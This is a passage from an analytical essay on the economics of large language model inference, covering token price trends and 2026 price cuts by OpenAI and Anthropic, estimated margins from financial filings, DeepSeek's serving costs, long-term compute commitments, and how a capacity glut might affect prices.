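| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
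| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as the previous Opus model, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 pricing cut signals a shift*. But five months later, OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra costs more per token than GPT-4o did two and a half years earlier.

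The newest models also use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model through a test rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. When they held spending per question constant, scores on the science questions improved roughly half as fast.

The cost of a task can therefore rise even when the price per token stays the same. Opus 4.7 had the same token prices as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40 per cent more per task, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

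### The cuts of 2026

Closed labs used to keep a model's price fixed after launch, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one exception in their data. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI began cutting the prices of models it had just launched.

On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the smallest of its three GPT-5.6 models, by 80 per cent and the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20 per cent, but left Sol, the strongest, at $5 and $30. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points out that Luna was only three weeks old, while such cuts had often come months after a launch. On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol to $4 and $20 as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

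Anthropic made its first big price cut on 1 September, for cached input only. Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5 for new input and output, but its cached rate was 25 cents instead of $1. On 22 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of the old Sol, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which cost 20 per cent less than Opus 5 for new input and output and 60 per cent less for cached input. A week later OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the cached rate.

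Because agents mostly reread stored text, the effect on a customer's bill depends heavily on the cached rate. Suppose that in a long programming session, an agent reads 10 million cached tokens and 300,000 new ones and writes 100,000. With Fable 5, the session costs 10 × $1 for cached input, 0.3 × $10 for new input and 0.1 × $50 for output, or $18. The table shows the cost of the same session with other models, using rates from Woolf's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

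| From | Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.10 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $1.00 | $10 | $50 | $18.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.50 | $5 | $30 | $9.50 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5 | $25 | $9.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.38 |
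| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | $0.40 | $4 | $20 | $7.20 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.25 | $10 | $50 | $10.50 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $10 | $50 | $18.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | $2 | $10 | $3.60 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $4 | $20 | $5.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.10 | $2 | $10 | $2.60 |

Moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 saves 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that Anthropic estimated. OpenAI's Sol line became 73 per cent cheaper in three months. The session costs $8.40 at the rates of Fable 5.2, the current version, which is less than half its cost with Fable 5 in June.

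Fable 5.1's cheaper cached input lowers the bill for a session like this one by 42 per cent, less than the 70 to 75 per cent Woolf estimates. He says cached text makes up 96 to 99 per cent of an agent's token spending. Here it makes up 96 per cent of the tokens but only 56 per cent of Fable 5's bill, because each cached token is so cheap. Fable 5.1 cuts that part of the bill by three-quarters.

Real bills would differ somewhat from the table. Both labs charge 25 per cent extra to store new input for reuse, which adds 75 cents to the Fable 5 session and 15 cents to the GPT-6.1 Sol one. The table also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens.

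Part of the summer's price drop only reversed an increase in the spring. GPT-5.5 doubled OpenAI's rates in April, so GPT-5.4 must have cost about $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, which is a fifth less for input and a third less for output. That is a much smaller drop than the one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Cheaper to serve, or thinner margins

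Gundlach and colleagues separated the effect of falling costs from that of shrinking margins by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose hosts have little room to overcharge. They assumed that open-weight prices fell only because costs did, and attributed any additional fall in closed-model prices to shrinking margins. Their figures imply the following yearly factors, which multiply to give the total.

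| Cause of the yearly fall | Science test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Better models and software were the largest cause of the price decline in both tests, while the effect of margins ranged from minor to substantial. The split is approximate. If hosts of open-weight models also accepted lower margins over the period, some of the decline attributed to software in the table was due to competition. The hardware factor is a long-run trend, but AI chip rents rose in 2026.

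*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes more than 100 per cent of the fall in prices to software and model design, and a slightly negative share to hardware. But its software figure is everything the hardware estimate doesn't explain, including shrinking margins, so the paper can't show that technology caused the fall.

Early margins may have been large. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (March 2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that GPT-4's launch price was 2, 4.5 or 18 times the cost of serving it. The multiple depends on whose prices for hosting open-weight models are used to estimate that cost. The calculation also relies on a rumour about GPT-4's size and assumes that serving a model of that size cost the same in 2023 as in 2025. If serving cost more in 2023, the markup was smaller.

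The day before it cut Luna's price in 2026, OpenAI published some figures on its savings in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). It said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent. Sol had also improved the small model that guesses its next tokens, which made generating them more than 15 per cent more efficient. OpenAI said that spreading requests better across its machines had saved a great deal more, but gave no figure.

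Together, the two gains with figures would cut the cost of a token by about 30 per cent, far less than Luna's 80 per cent price cut. If Luna's serving cost also fell by 30 per cent after launch and the new price just covers it, the gross margin at launch was about 71 per cent. Unless other savings were very large, Luna must have had a high margin at launch or been sold below cost after the cut.

Luna's new price probably still covers what it costs OpenAI to run. At the new rates, the agent session comes to 3.7 cents per million tokens, while SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about half a cent per million tokens to serve. OpenAI would lose money only if Luna were several times more expensive to run than that model, though OpenAI's accounts would be better evidence of this than its prices.

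Cheaper serving also can't explain why OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent but left Sol's unchanged. Savings in software that the three models share should have lowered all three prices by similar percentages, and Sol was the model whose token production had become more efficient. Customers could pay double to run Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed.

The cuts were deepest where open-weight models compete hardest. At Luna's launch price, the agent session cost $1.90, 19 times as much as with DeepSeek V4 Flash. After the July cut it cost four times as much as with Flash, and with GPT-6 Luna in September less than twice as much. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on the chart in OpenAI's announcement that compares models by quality and cost per task.

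Luna had no close competitor at Anthropic, so OpenAI didn't need to give up its margin to win customers from there. Sol did have one, and its price cuts look more like rivalry between the two labs. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July at nearly the same price as Sol, and OpenAI's promotion followed four weeks later. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) links that cut to competition from both Anthropic and Chinese models. When GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol, the cached rate fell from 10 per cent of the input rate to 5 per cent, the ratio Anthropic had introduced with Opus 5.5 a week earlier.

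Rivals' prices can also move together because they find the same savings at the same time. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that its price reflected this. A lab can't design a cheaper model in the few weeks between announcements, so rivalry probably affected when the labs passed on their savings, and how much, more than whether they had any. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September as good value for money, and that within a day the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had removed much of its price advantage.

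OpenAI cut Luna's price while it was short of computing capacity. It said in the same engineering account that demand for models was growing faster than capacity. A seller with full machines normally gains nothing by cutting its price, but Luna needs much less computing than Sol, so customers who moved their simpler work to it would free machines for others. OpenAI also stood to lose that work permanently to open-weight models if it waited until it had spare capacity.

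Some of the low prices began as temporary offers, which would fit with labs selling at a loss to win customers. So far the labs have mostly kept these prices or cut them further. Anthropic planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 after its launch period, but made the launch price permanent on 10 August. OpenAI's promotion on the old Sol still had two months to run when GPT-6 Sol came out at half the price. These prices could still be subsidized, since both labs are still raising money and competing for customers. A lab can also raise its prices with the next model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

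Customers have responded to lower prices by buying more. According to figures Woolf cites from Vercel's gateway, the average cost per token in October was 43 per cent of its April level, but total spending had risen. Some of the drop in average cost came from customers moving to cheaper models, so it overstates how much the labs cut their prices.

### Different prices for the same model

Hosts of open-weight models sell the same models, so their prices are a natural experiment in price competition. If customers cared only about price, every host would have to charge about the same.

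MIRI's researcher compared hosts' list prices in December 2024 and January 2025, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Cheapest host | Median host | Most expensive host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 |

The most expensive host charged 10 to 15 times as much as the cheapest. Mixtral 8x22B had only five hosts, but their prices still ranged from $0.60 to $3.00.

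Speed could account for much of the gap, since fast service for one model cost 13 times as much as slow service in SemiAnalysis' tests. But a MIRI researcher found that cheaper hosts were slower for only some models, so paying more doesn't always get buyers faster service.

Hosts may also be selling slightly different products, because some store parameters less precisely to save money. MIRI's researcher left out hosts that disclosed doing this, including one that offered DeepSeek-V3 for 25 cents. If any others did it secretly, some of the lowest prices would look better than they are.

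Reliability and convenience matter most to large companies. A bank that uses Amazon's cloud already has a contract, a completed security review and billing in place. It would have to repeat all of that to buy from an unfamiliar host, which might cost more than switching saved.

None of these reasons explains one pair of prices at Amazon. Its cloud charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model of the same size. The buyer's contract was the same for both, and the two should have cost about the same to serve. Anyone still paying the higher price either hadn't noticed the newer model or didn't think the savings were worth retesting their software. There may have been few such buyers, but list prices don't show how much each host sells.

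Many buyers have little reason to compare hosts. A small firm that uses 20 million tokens a month would save $54 a month by moving from the most expensive host of Llama 3.1 70B to the cheapest, while a firm that uses 5 billion would save $13,500. Large users should therefore end up with cheaper hosts or negotiate discounts, so the average price buyers pay is probably closer to the bottom of the range than the average list price is.

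Evidence from 2025 suggests that price differences between hosts didn't disappear as more hosts entered. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host gains only about 1.1 per cent more sales from a 1 per cent price cut, which means that buyers were still slow to switch to a cheaper seller of the same model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price of some older models rose, usually because a cheap host had stopped offering them. Customers who stayed with those models had to pay more, even as newer ones became cheaper.

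Competition still seems to hold down the lowest prices. A MIRI researcher found that the lowest price for a million tokens closely tracked the model's size, at about 2 cents for every 10 billion parameters plus a fixed 3 cents. Prices this closely tied to size probably reflect running costs, though some of the cheapest hosts may have been losing money to attract customers.

Closed models lack even this cheap end of the market. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, Amazon matched the new prices, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). A buyer who wants Luna for less has to wait for OpenAI to cut the price again or use a different model.

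## What the sellers earn and what they have promised to pay for computing

Financial accounts are better evidence of sellers' margins than price lists, but until late 2026 the public knew about OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts mainly through press reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, became available to investors on 26 October 2026. A week later the company added its results for July to September.

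### GPT-5's four months

Altman shares Amodei's view that each model earns back its own development cost. *Can AI companies become profitable?*, by Epoch AI researchers Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), tests this on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish its finances by model, so the test uses all the company's sales in those four months, including ChatGPT subscriptions.

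| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4.3 billion |
| Staff, apart from research | $1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion |

The gross margin after computing costs was about 30 per cent, and other costs used it up. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, and counting that payment would have turned break-even into a loss. Sevilla and colleagues leave it out because they see it as dividing profit between two companies, not as a cost of running models.

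The computing figure is the least certain of the large ones. In January 2026 the three estimated the gross margin at 48 per cent, then cut it to 30 per cent in March after learning that inference had cost more than they thought. They now give a range of 25 to 45 per cent.

GPT-5 didn't last long enough to repay its development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between releasing its previous leading model, o3, in April and launching GPT-5 in August. It then earned a gross profit of about $2 billion from GPT-5 over four months, or half a billion a month. At that rate, it needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

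Sevilla and colleagues admit that any choice of research period is arbitrary. Counting the work on earlier reasoning models would raise the cost, but much of what OpenAI learned from GPT-5 will also have helped its successors.

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and a margin of 33 per cent after inference costs, down from about 40 per cent in 2024. That implies it spent $8.8 billion on running models. Only about $4.5 billion of that went on paying users, according to a report in The Information that Sevilla and colleagues cite. The rest went on people who used ChatGPT for free.

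OpenAI's margin on paying users alone was about 66 per cent, which means it charged them nearly three times what their computing cost. It spent about half of that surplus on free users, leaving an overall margin of 33 per cent. The overall figure therefore makes OpenAI's prices look much closer to cost than they were.

### Anthropic's margin

The table shows Anthropic's three reported quarters of 2026. Most figures come from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. The first quarter's computing bill is the half-year total minus the second quarter's bill.

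| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic calls the fourth column "compute efficiency". It had improved quickly from early 2025, when the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

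Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, because the bill covers more than serving customers. But the ratio does set a lower limit on the margin. All of Anthropic's computing, including research, took 48 per cent of revenue in the second quarter and 58 per cent in the third, and serving customers can't have taken more than that. Before other direct costs such as customer support, the gross margin was therefore at least 52 per cent in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third.

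The true margin was probably much higher. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin of 85 per cent, the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A year earlier, serving customers had cost about $1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion, a margin of 12 per cent. Revenue grew 14-fold over that year, while the cost of serving customers only a little more than doubled.

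Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter margin at about 44 per cent. That estimate could be right only if Anthropic had done no research computing and still had large direct costs besides computing.

Estimates of serving costs also make a margin of 85 per cent believable. The long programming session priced in the previous section costs the customer 81 cents per million tokens with Fable 5.2. By SemiAnalysis' figures, serving a model of about that size costs 4 to 11 cents per million tokens on chips the seller owns. A lab that rents its chips pays more, and large customers get discounts, but the gap between price and cost is wide enough to allow for both.

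Accounting choices could still make Anthropic's 85 per cent look higher than it should. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counted the computing for free users as marketing in early 2025. If Anthropic does the same, its figure covers only paying customers and should be compared with OpenAI's 66 per cent for 2025, not its 33 per cent.

Anthropic books sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft gross, meaning that it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. The cut is undisclosed, but if it were 20 per cent and these sales were 40 per cent of the total, counting only what Anthropic keeps would lower its revenue by 8 per cent. The second-quarter minimum would fall from 52 per cent to 48, and the 85 per cent margin would fall to 84. The method matters more when comparing labs, because a lab that books the net amount will report lower revenue,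 and appear to spend a larger share of it on computing, than one with identical business that books the gross.

Anthropic's gross profit for the half-year was about $13.9 billion. Kahn reports that it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, which can't be correct as described, because Anthropic's entire computing bill was $8.9 billion. The figure is more likely the whole research budget, including salaries. If so, Anthropic's gross profit covered its research and left $4.2 billion for selling, administration and other costs, which came to about $4.9 billion. By comparison, GPT-5's gross profit covered only two-fifths of the research before its launch.

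Anthropic's prices in 2026 were therefore far above its serving cost and close to its full cost. The company also had little time to charge those prices on each model. More than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*.

### DeepSeek's account of one day

The most detailed published figures on serving costs come from DeepSeek, an open-weight lab. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) covers 24 hours of traffic at the end of February 2025, when DeepSeek used an average of about 227 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the machines cost $87,072 for the day.

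The machines processed 342 billion cached input tokens, 266 billion new ones and 168 billion tokens of output. At the list prices of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, these would have brought in:

- 342 billion × $0.14 per million = $48,000 for cached input;
- 266 billion × $0.55 per million = $146,000 for new input;
- 168 billion × $2.19 per million = $368,000 for output.

The total was $562,027. DeepSeek announced a theoretical profit of 545 per cent of cost, which is a gross margin of about 85 per cent of revenue.

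DeepSeek said that its actual revenue was much lower. Its calculation leaves out several things:

- **Free users.** DeepSeek's website and app charged nothing, but their traffic counted towards the theoretical revenue.
- **Cheaper models and night-time discounts.** Some of the traffic went to V3, which sold for about half as much as R1. At V3's prices for everything, the margin would have been about 69 per cent.
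- **Machines held for busy hours.** DeepSeek needed 278 machines at its peak and used the spare ones for research when traffic was low. A host that had to pay for all 278 all day would have spent $107,000 and had a margin of 81 per cent.
- **Research, training and staff.** None of these appear in the costs.

Even so, DeepSeek would have covered its assumed rent by collecting one-sixth of the theoretical revenue. R1 was among the cheapest models of its ability at the time, yet its list price was about six times its serving cost.

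### The sceptics' reading

Ed Zitron, a technology writer who has long argued that AI companies lose money on what they sell, reported in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share With Microsoft* (2025) that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference at Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. He cited documents he had seen. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue over the same months was $866 million. If that share was 20 per cent, OpenAI's revenue was $4.3 billion, half of what it spent on inference.

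The revenue part of this argument is weak because Microsoft also pays OpenAI a share of some of its own sales. If the $866 million was what remained after subtracting those payments, OpenAI's revenue was higher than $4.3 billion. The $13.1 billion later reported for the whole year also suggests that it was higher.

Zitron's cost figure is harder to dismiss. If OpenAI's inference cost $8.8 billion in 2025, his figure for the first nine months leaves almost nothing for the last three. By his numbers, OpenAI spent about $3.7 billion in the third quarter. If it spent that much again in the fourth, inference cost more than $12 billion for the year and the margin was about 6 per cent instead of 33. One possible explanation is that Microsoft's records count all running of models as inference, including when labs run them to produce training data. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published figures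 that would settle the question.

In September 2026 John Gruber, another technology writer, dismissed reports that Anthropic had become profitable, linking to a piece by Zitron. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, wrote that the company was feeding such stories to the press without defining its accounting methods, and wouldn't make the claim in writing. Four weeks later Anthropic reported in writing an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter under standard accounting rules. But it made a loss in the following quarter, so it still hasn't shown it can stay profitable.

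Kedrosky, an investor and writer, accepts the accounts but doubts that the business will last. He describes Anthropic as "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig" because it earned $1.1 billion of interest on its cash in the first half of 2026 and lost about $700 million on operations. He notes that about 80 per cent of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use, so falling token prices hurt it directly. He expects the premium on new models to shrink as models become more alike.

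In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same half-year as proof that Anthropic is profitable. He points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and to the source of the company's net loss, most of which involved no cash payment. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The increase made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months.

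Mowshowitz is right about the notes, but cash flow makes Anthropic look better than it should because it leaves out the shares Anthropic gives its employees, which are a real cost to the other owners. Operating profit includes that cost, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over nine months. Neither measure supports the stronger sceptical claim that labs sell tokens for less than they cost to produce.

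### $895 billion of promises

On 2 November Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The largest items include $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's chips through Broadcom and at least $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the Google cloud figure had risen by almost $7 billion in a week. EconoTimes reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments.

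| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic can't cancel most of its AI commitments. About $214 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which leaves roughly three-quarters firm. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives a similar share from the October filing, with 70 per cent of $630 billion non-cancellable.

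Some contracts are much easier to cancel. SpaceX rents Anthropic two clusters of computers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That would help Anthropic if demand fell, but it also lets SpaceX, which sells a competing model, take back capacity that Anthropic rents for $15 billion a year.

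At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, one-fifth of what Anthropic must pay for computing over the next 12 months. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. Five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

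Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to companies that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years, according to Kahn. These deals make its revenue safer but reduce its margin.

To keep earning $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027. Starting from $17 billion a quarter, revenue would have to grow about 25 per cent a quarter, which is slower than the 144 per cent growth in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. But by 2028 its computing payments average $116 billion a year, which would require $200 billion of revenue at the same ratio, and Anthropic will probably have signed more contracts by then.

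Anthropic could pay next year's bills even if growth stopped. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It also offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A shortfall in demand would therefore probably lower prices well before it bankrupted the company.

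### What a glut would do to prices

Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, because the payments start when the planes arrive, whether or not the seats are full. The airline can then cut the price of the last empty seat a long way, because it has already paid for the flight.

Suppose a lab has agreed to pay $10 billion a year for computing capacity that can serve 5,000 trillion tokens a year. At full use, each million tokens costs the lab $2, and it plans to sell them for $4. When the capacity arrives, customers want only 3,000 trillion tokens at that price, so two-fifths of it sits idle.

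A bank that uses a rival's model then offers to move 1,000 trillion tokens a year to the lab for $1 per million. The lab has already committed to pay for the machines, so the whole $1 billion in revenue is a gain. Without that commitment it would refuse, because serving the bank would cost $2 billion. The rival also has idle machines, and it offers the bank a price of 90 cents per million tokens.

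| What happens | Tokens sold (trillions) | Revenue | After paying for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | 5,000 at $4 | $20 billion | gain of $10 billion |
| Demand disappoints, price holds | 3,000 at $4 | $12 billion | gain of $2 billion |
| Only the bank gets a discount | 3,000 at $4, 1,000 at $1 | $13 billion | gain of $3 billion |
| Every customer pays $1 | 5,000 at $1 | $5 billion | loss of $5 billion |
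| Price falls to electricity cost | 5,000 at $0.20 | $1 billion | loss of $9 billion |

A discount benefits the lab that offers it only if the lab's other customers don't find out. Once they demand the same rate, every seller loses. Sellers keep undercutting each other until the price falls to what those who own their machines pay for electricity. A lab that pays a cloud provider a fixed fee, with power included, spends almost nothing extra to run an idle machine, so it could charge even less.

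In the Qwen3.5 test on Nvidia's B200, a million tokens cost 21 cents at September's rents, 5.4 cents at the chip owner's cost and half a cent in electricity. In a mild glut, rents would fall towards the owner's cost, and hosts that rent could cut their prices by up to three-quarters without losing money. In a severe glut, owners would accept any price above the half-cent cost of electricity.

Bankruptcies wouldn't end the glut, because the chips would still exist. If a lab stopped paying, its cloud provider would take back the machines and rent them to someone else, perhaps to run open-weight models. Prices would recover when old chips wore out or demand caught up.

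The lab in the example needs sales to grow by two-thirds to fill its machines. That would take four months at Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate of 47 per cent a quarter, or 16 months at 10 per cent a quarter. Using idle machines for research, as Amodei expects, could therefore see a lab through a short glut but probably not a long one.

Outsiders would have trouble seeing a glut coming. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many tokens it sells, or how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. They want AI companies to report volumes, prices and costs per token, as oil producers must for each barrel. Changes in accounting will also make profits harder to interpret. Anthropic records rented cloud services as an expense when the capacity becomes available, but spreads the cost of leased equipment over years, more like an investment.

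### Why scarcity held prices up in 2026

Anthropic, by contrast, had too little computing capacity in 2026. It had ordered much of that year's capacity in 2025, when it was earning less than $1 billion in some quarters, and demand then grew far beyond its plans. Its high margin was partly a result of this shortage. In the second quarter, computing costs rose 64 per cent while revenue rose 144 per cent, which is largely why the ratio reached $2.08.

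Anthropic made up the difference with short-term rentals, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, half of its computing bill. It hasn't said how much more they cost than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50 per cent, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the premium would explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar of computing from about $2.07 to $1.72.

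It would also explain the loss. Anthropic's operating result would otherwise have been $1.7 billion better, a profit of $1.1 billion instead of a loss of $567 million. The quarter included another unusual cost, a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity with company shares. Even without that charge and employees' share awards, the operating margin fell from 19 per cent to 15, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

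The short-term rentals explain why nobody was selling frontier tokens for the price of electricity. To serve a new customer, Anthropic had to rent another expensive machine or take one from its researchers, so an extra token cost it much more than the electricity used to produce it.

Competition lowered prices during the shortage, but this had little effect on Anthropic's accounts. The company estimated that price reductions on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.4 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned. Without them, the ratio would have been $1.78 instead of $1.72. Its largest cuts came in September, too late to affect most of the third quarter, so they should have a larger effect in the fourth.

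Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper capacity in data centres dedicated to its own use. That should lower the cost of each token, but it will also commit the company to paying for machines it can't return. Much of the capacity that labs ordered during the 2026 shortage will arrive in 2027 and 2028, so they will all have to find customers for it at about the same time.

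## Which providers would keep an advantage

When prices fall, some sellers lose far more than others. Five things help a seller keep making money: a lower serving cost than its rivals, better models, customers who find it hard to leave, enough money to outlast losses, and legal permission to sell. How much each one is worth depends on where prices settle. There are three outcomes to compare:

- Prices at serving cost: even the newest models sell for little more than it costs to run them. The invented lab that spends $2 to serve a million tokens charges about $2.
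- A lasting frontier premium: the best models go on selling for several times their serving cost, as Anthropic's did in 2026, while models a few months behind sell near cost.
- A few sellers with moderate margins: three or four labs with similar models charge enough to pay for research but compete too hard to charge much more. At gross margins of 20 to 50 per cent, the invented lab's price would be between $2.50 and $4.

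If prices settle at serving cost, cheap chips matter most. If the premium for better models lasts, model quality matters most. If a few sellers share the market, a lab most needs money, because it has to pay for research every year to remain one of them.

| Provider | Prices at serving cost | Lasting frontier premium | A few sellers, moderate margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gains from cheap chips and its own products | Gains if Gemini leads, and earns rent from Anthropic if not | Gains as one of the few |
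| Amazon and Microsoft | Gain computing customers, lose on their stakes in labs | Gain as suppliers and shareholders | Gain as suppliers and shareholders |
| OpenAI | Loses on business sales, saves on free users | Gains while its models are near the best | Gains if it can pay for its computing |
| Anthropic | Loses the most | Gains the most | Gains, with lower margins than in 2026 |
| Meta | Gains as a user of AI | Gains little without a better model | Gains if it becomes one of the few |
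| SpaceX | Loses on models and rent | Earns rent from a stronger lab | Gains if it becomes one of the few |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | Keep many users, earn little | Keep routine work | Keep the leaders' prices down, earn little |
| Inference hosts | Gain work at thin margins | Keep routine work | Gain customers who find the labs too expensive |

### Google

Google has the strongest position overall. In one test, its own chips produced tokens for about 40 per cent less than it cost owners of Nvidia's B200 to produce them. Google can also use its models in the Gemini app, which Sacra reports passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, and in Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. If tokens sold at cost, Google would still earn money from advertising and subscriptions in these products.

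Google earns money even when customers choose Claude over Gemini. Anthropic spends more than half its revenue on computing, and Google is one of its largest suppliers. Google also reportedly owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to The State of AI.

A lack of money is unlikely to hold Google back. In June 2026 it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, more than Anthropic hoped to raise in its IPO. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cited Google's plans as a reason Anthropic's lead with business customers could be fleeting.

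Google is weakest with those business customers. At the end of 2025 it had 21 per cent of their spending on models, about half of Anthropic's share, despite its cheaper chips and its existing relationships with its cloud customers. Its hold on consumers may also be weaker than it was in search. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that Google could not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini. An AI answer that replaces a search can also replace the advertisements beside it.

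### Amazon and Microsoft

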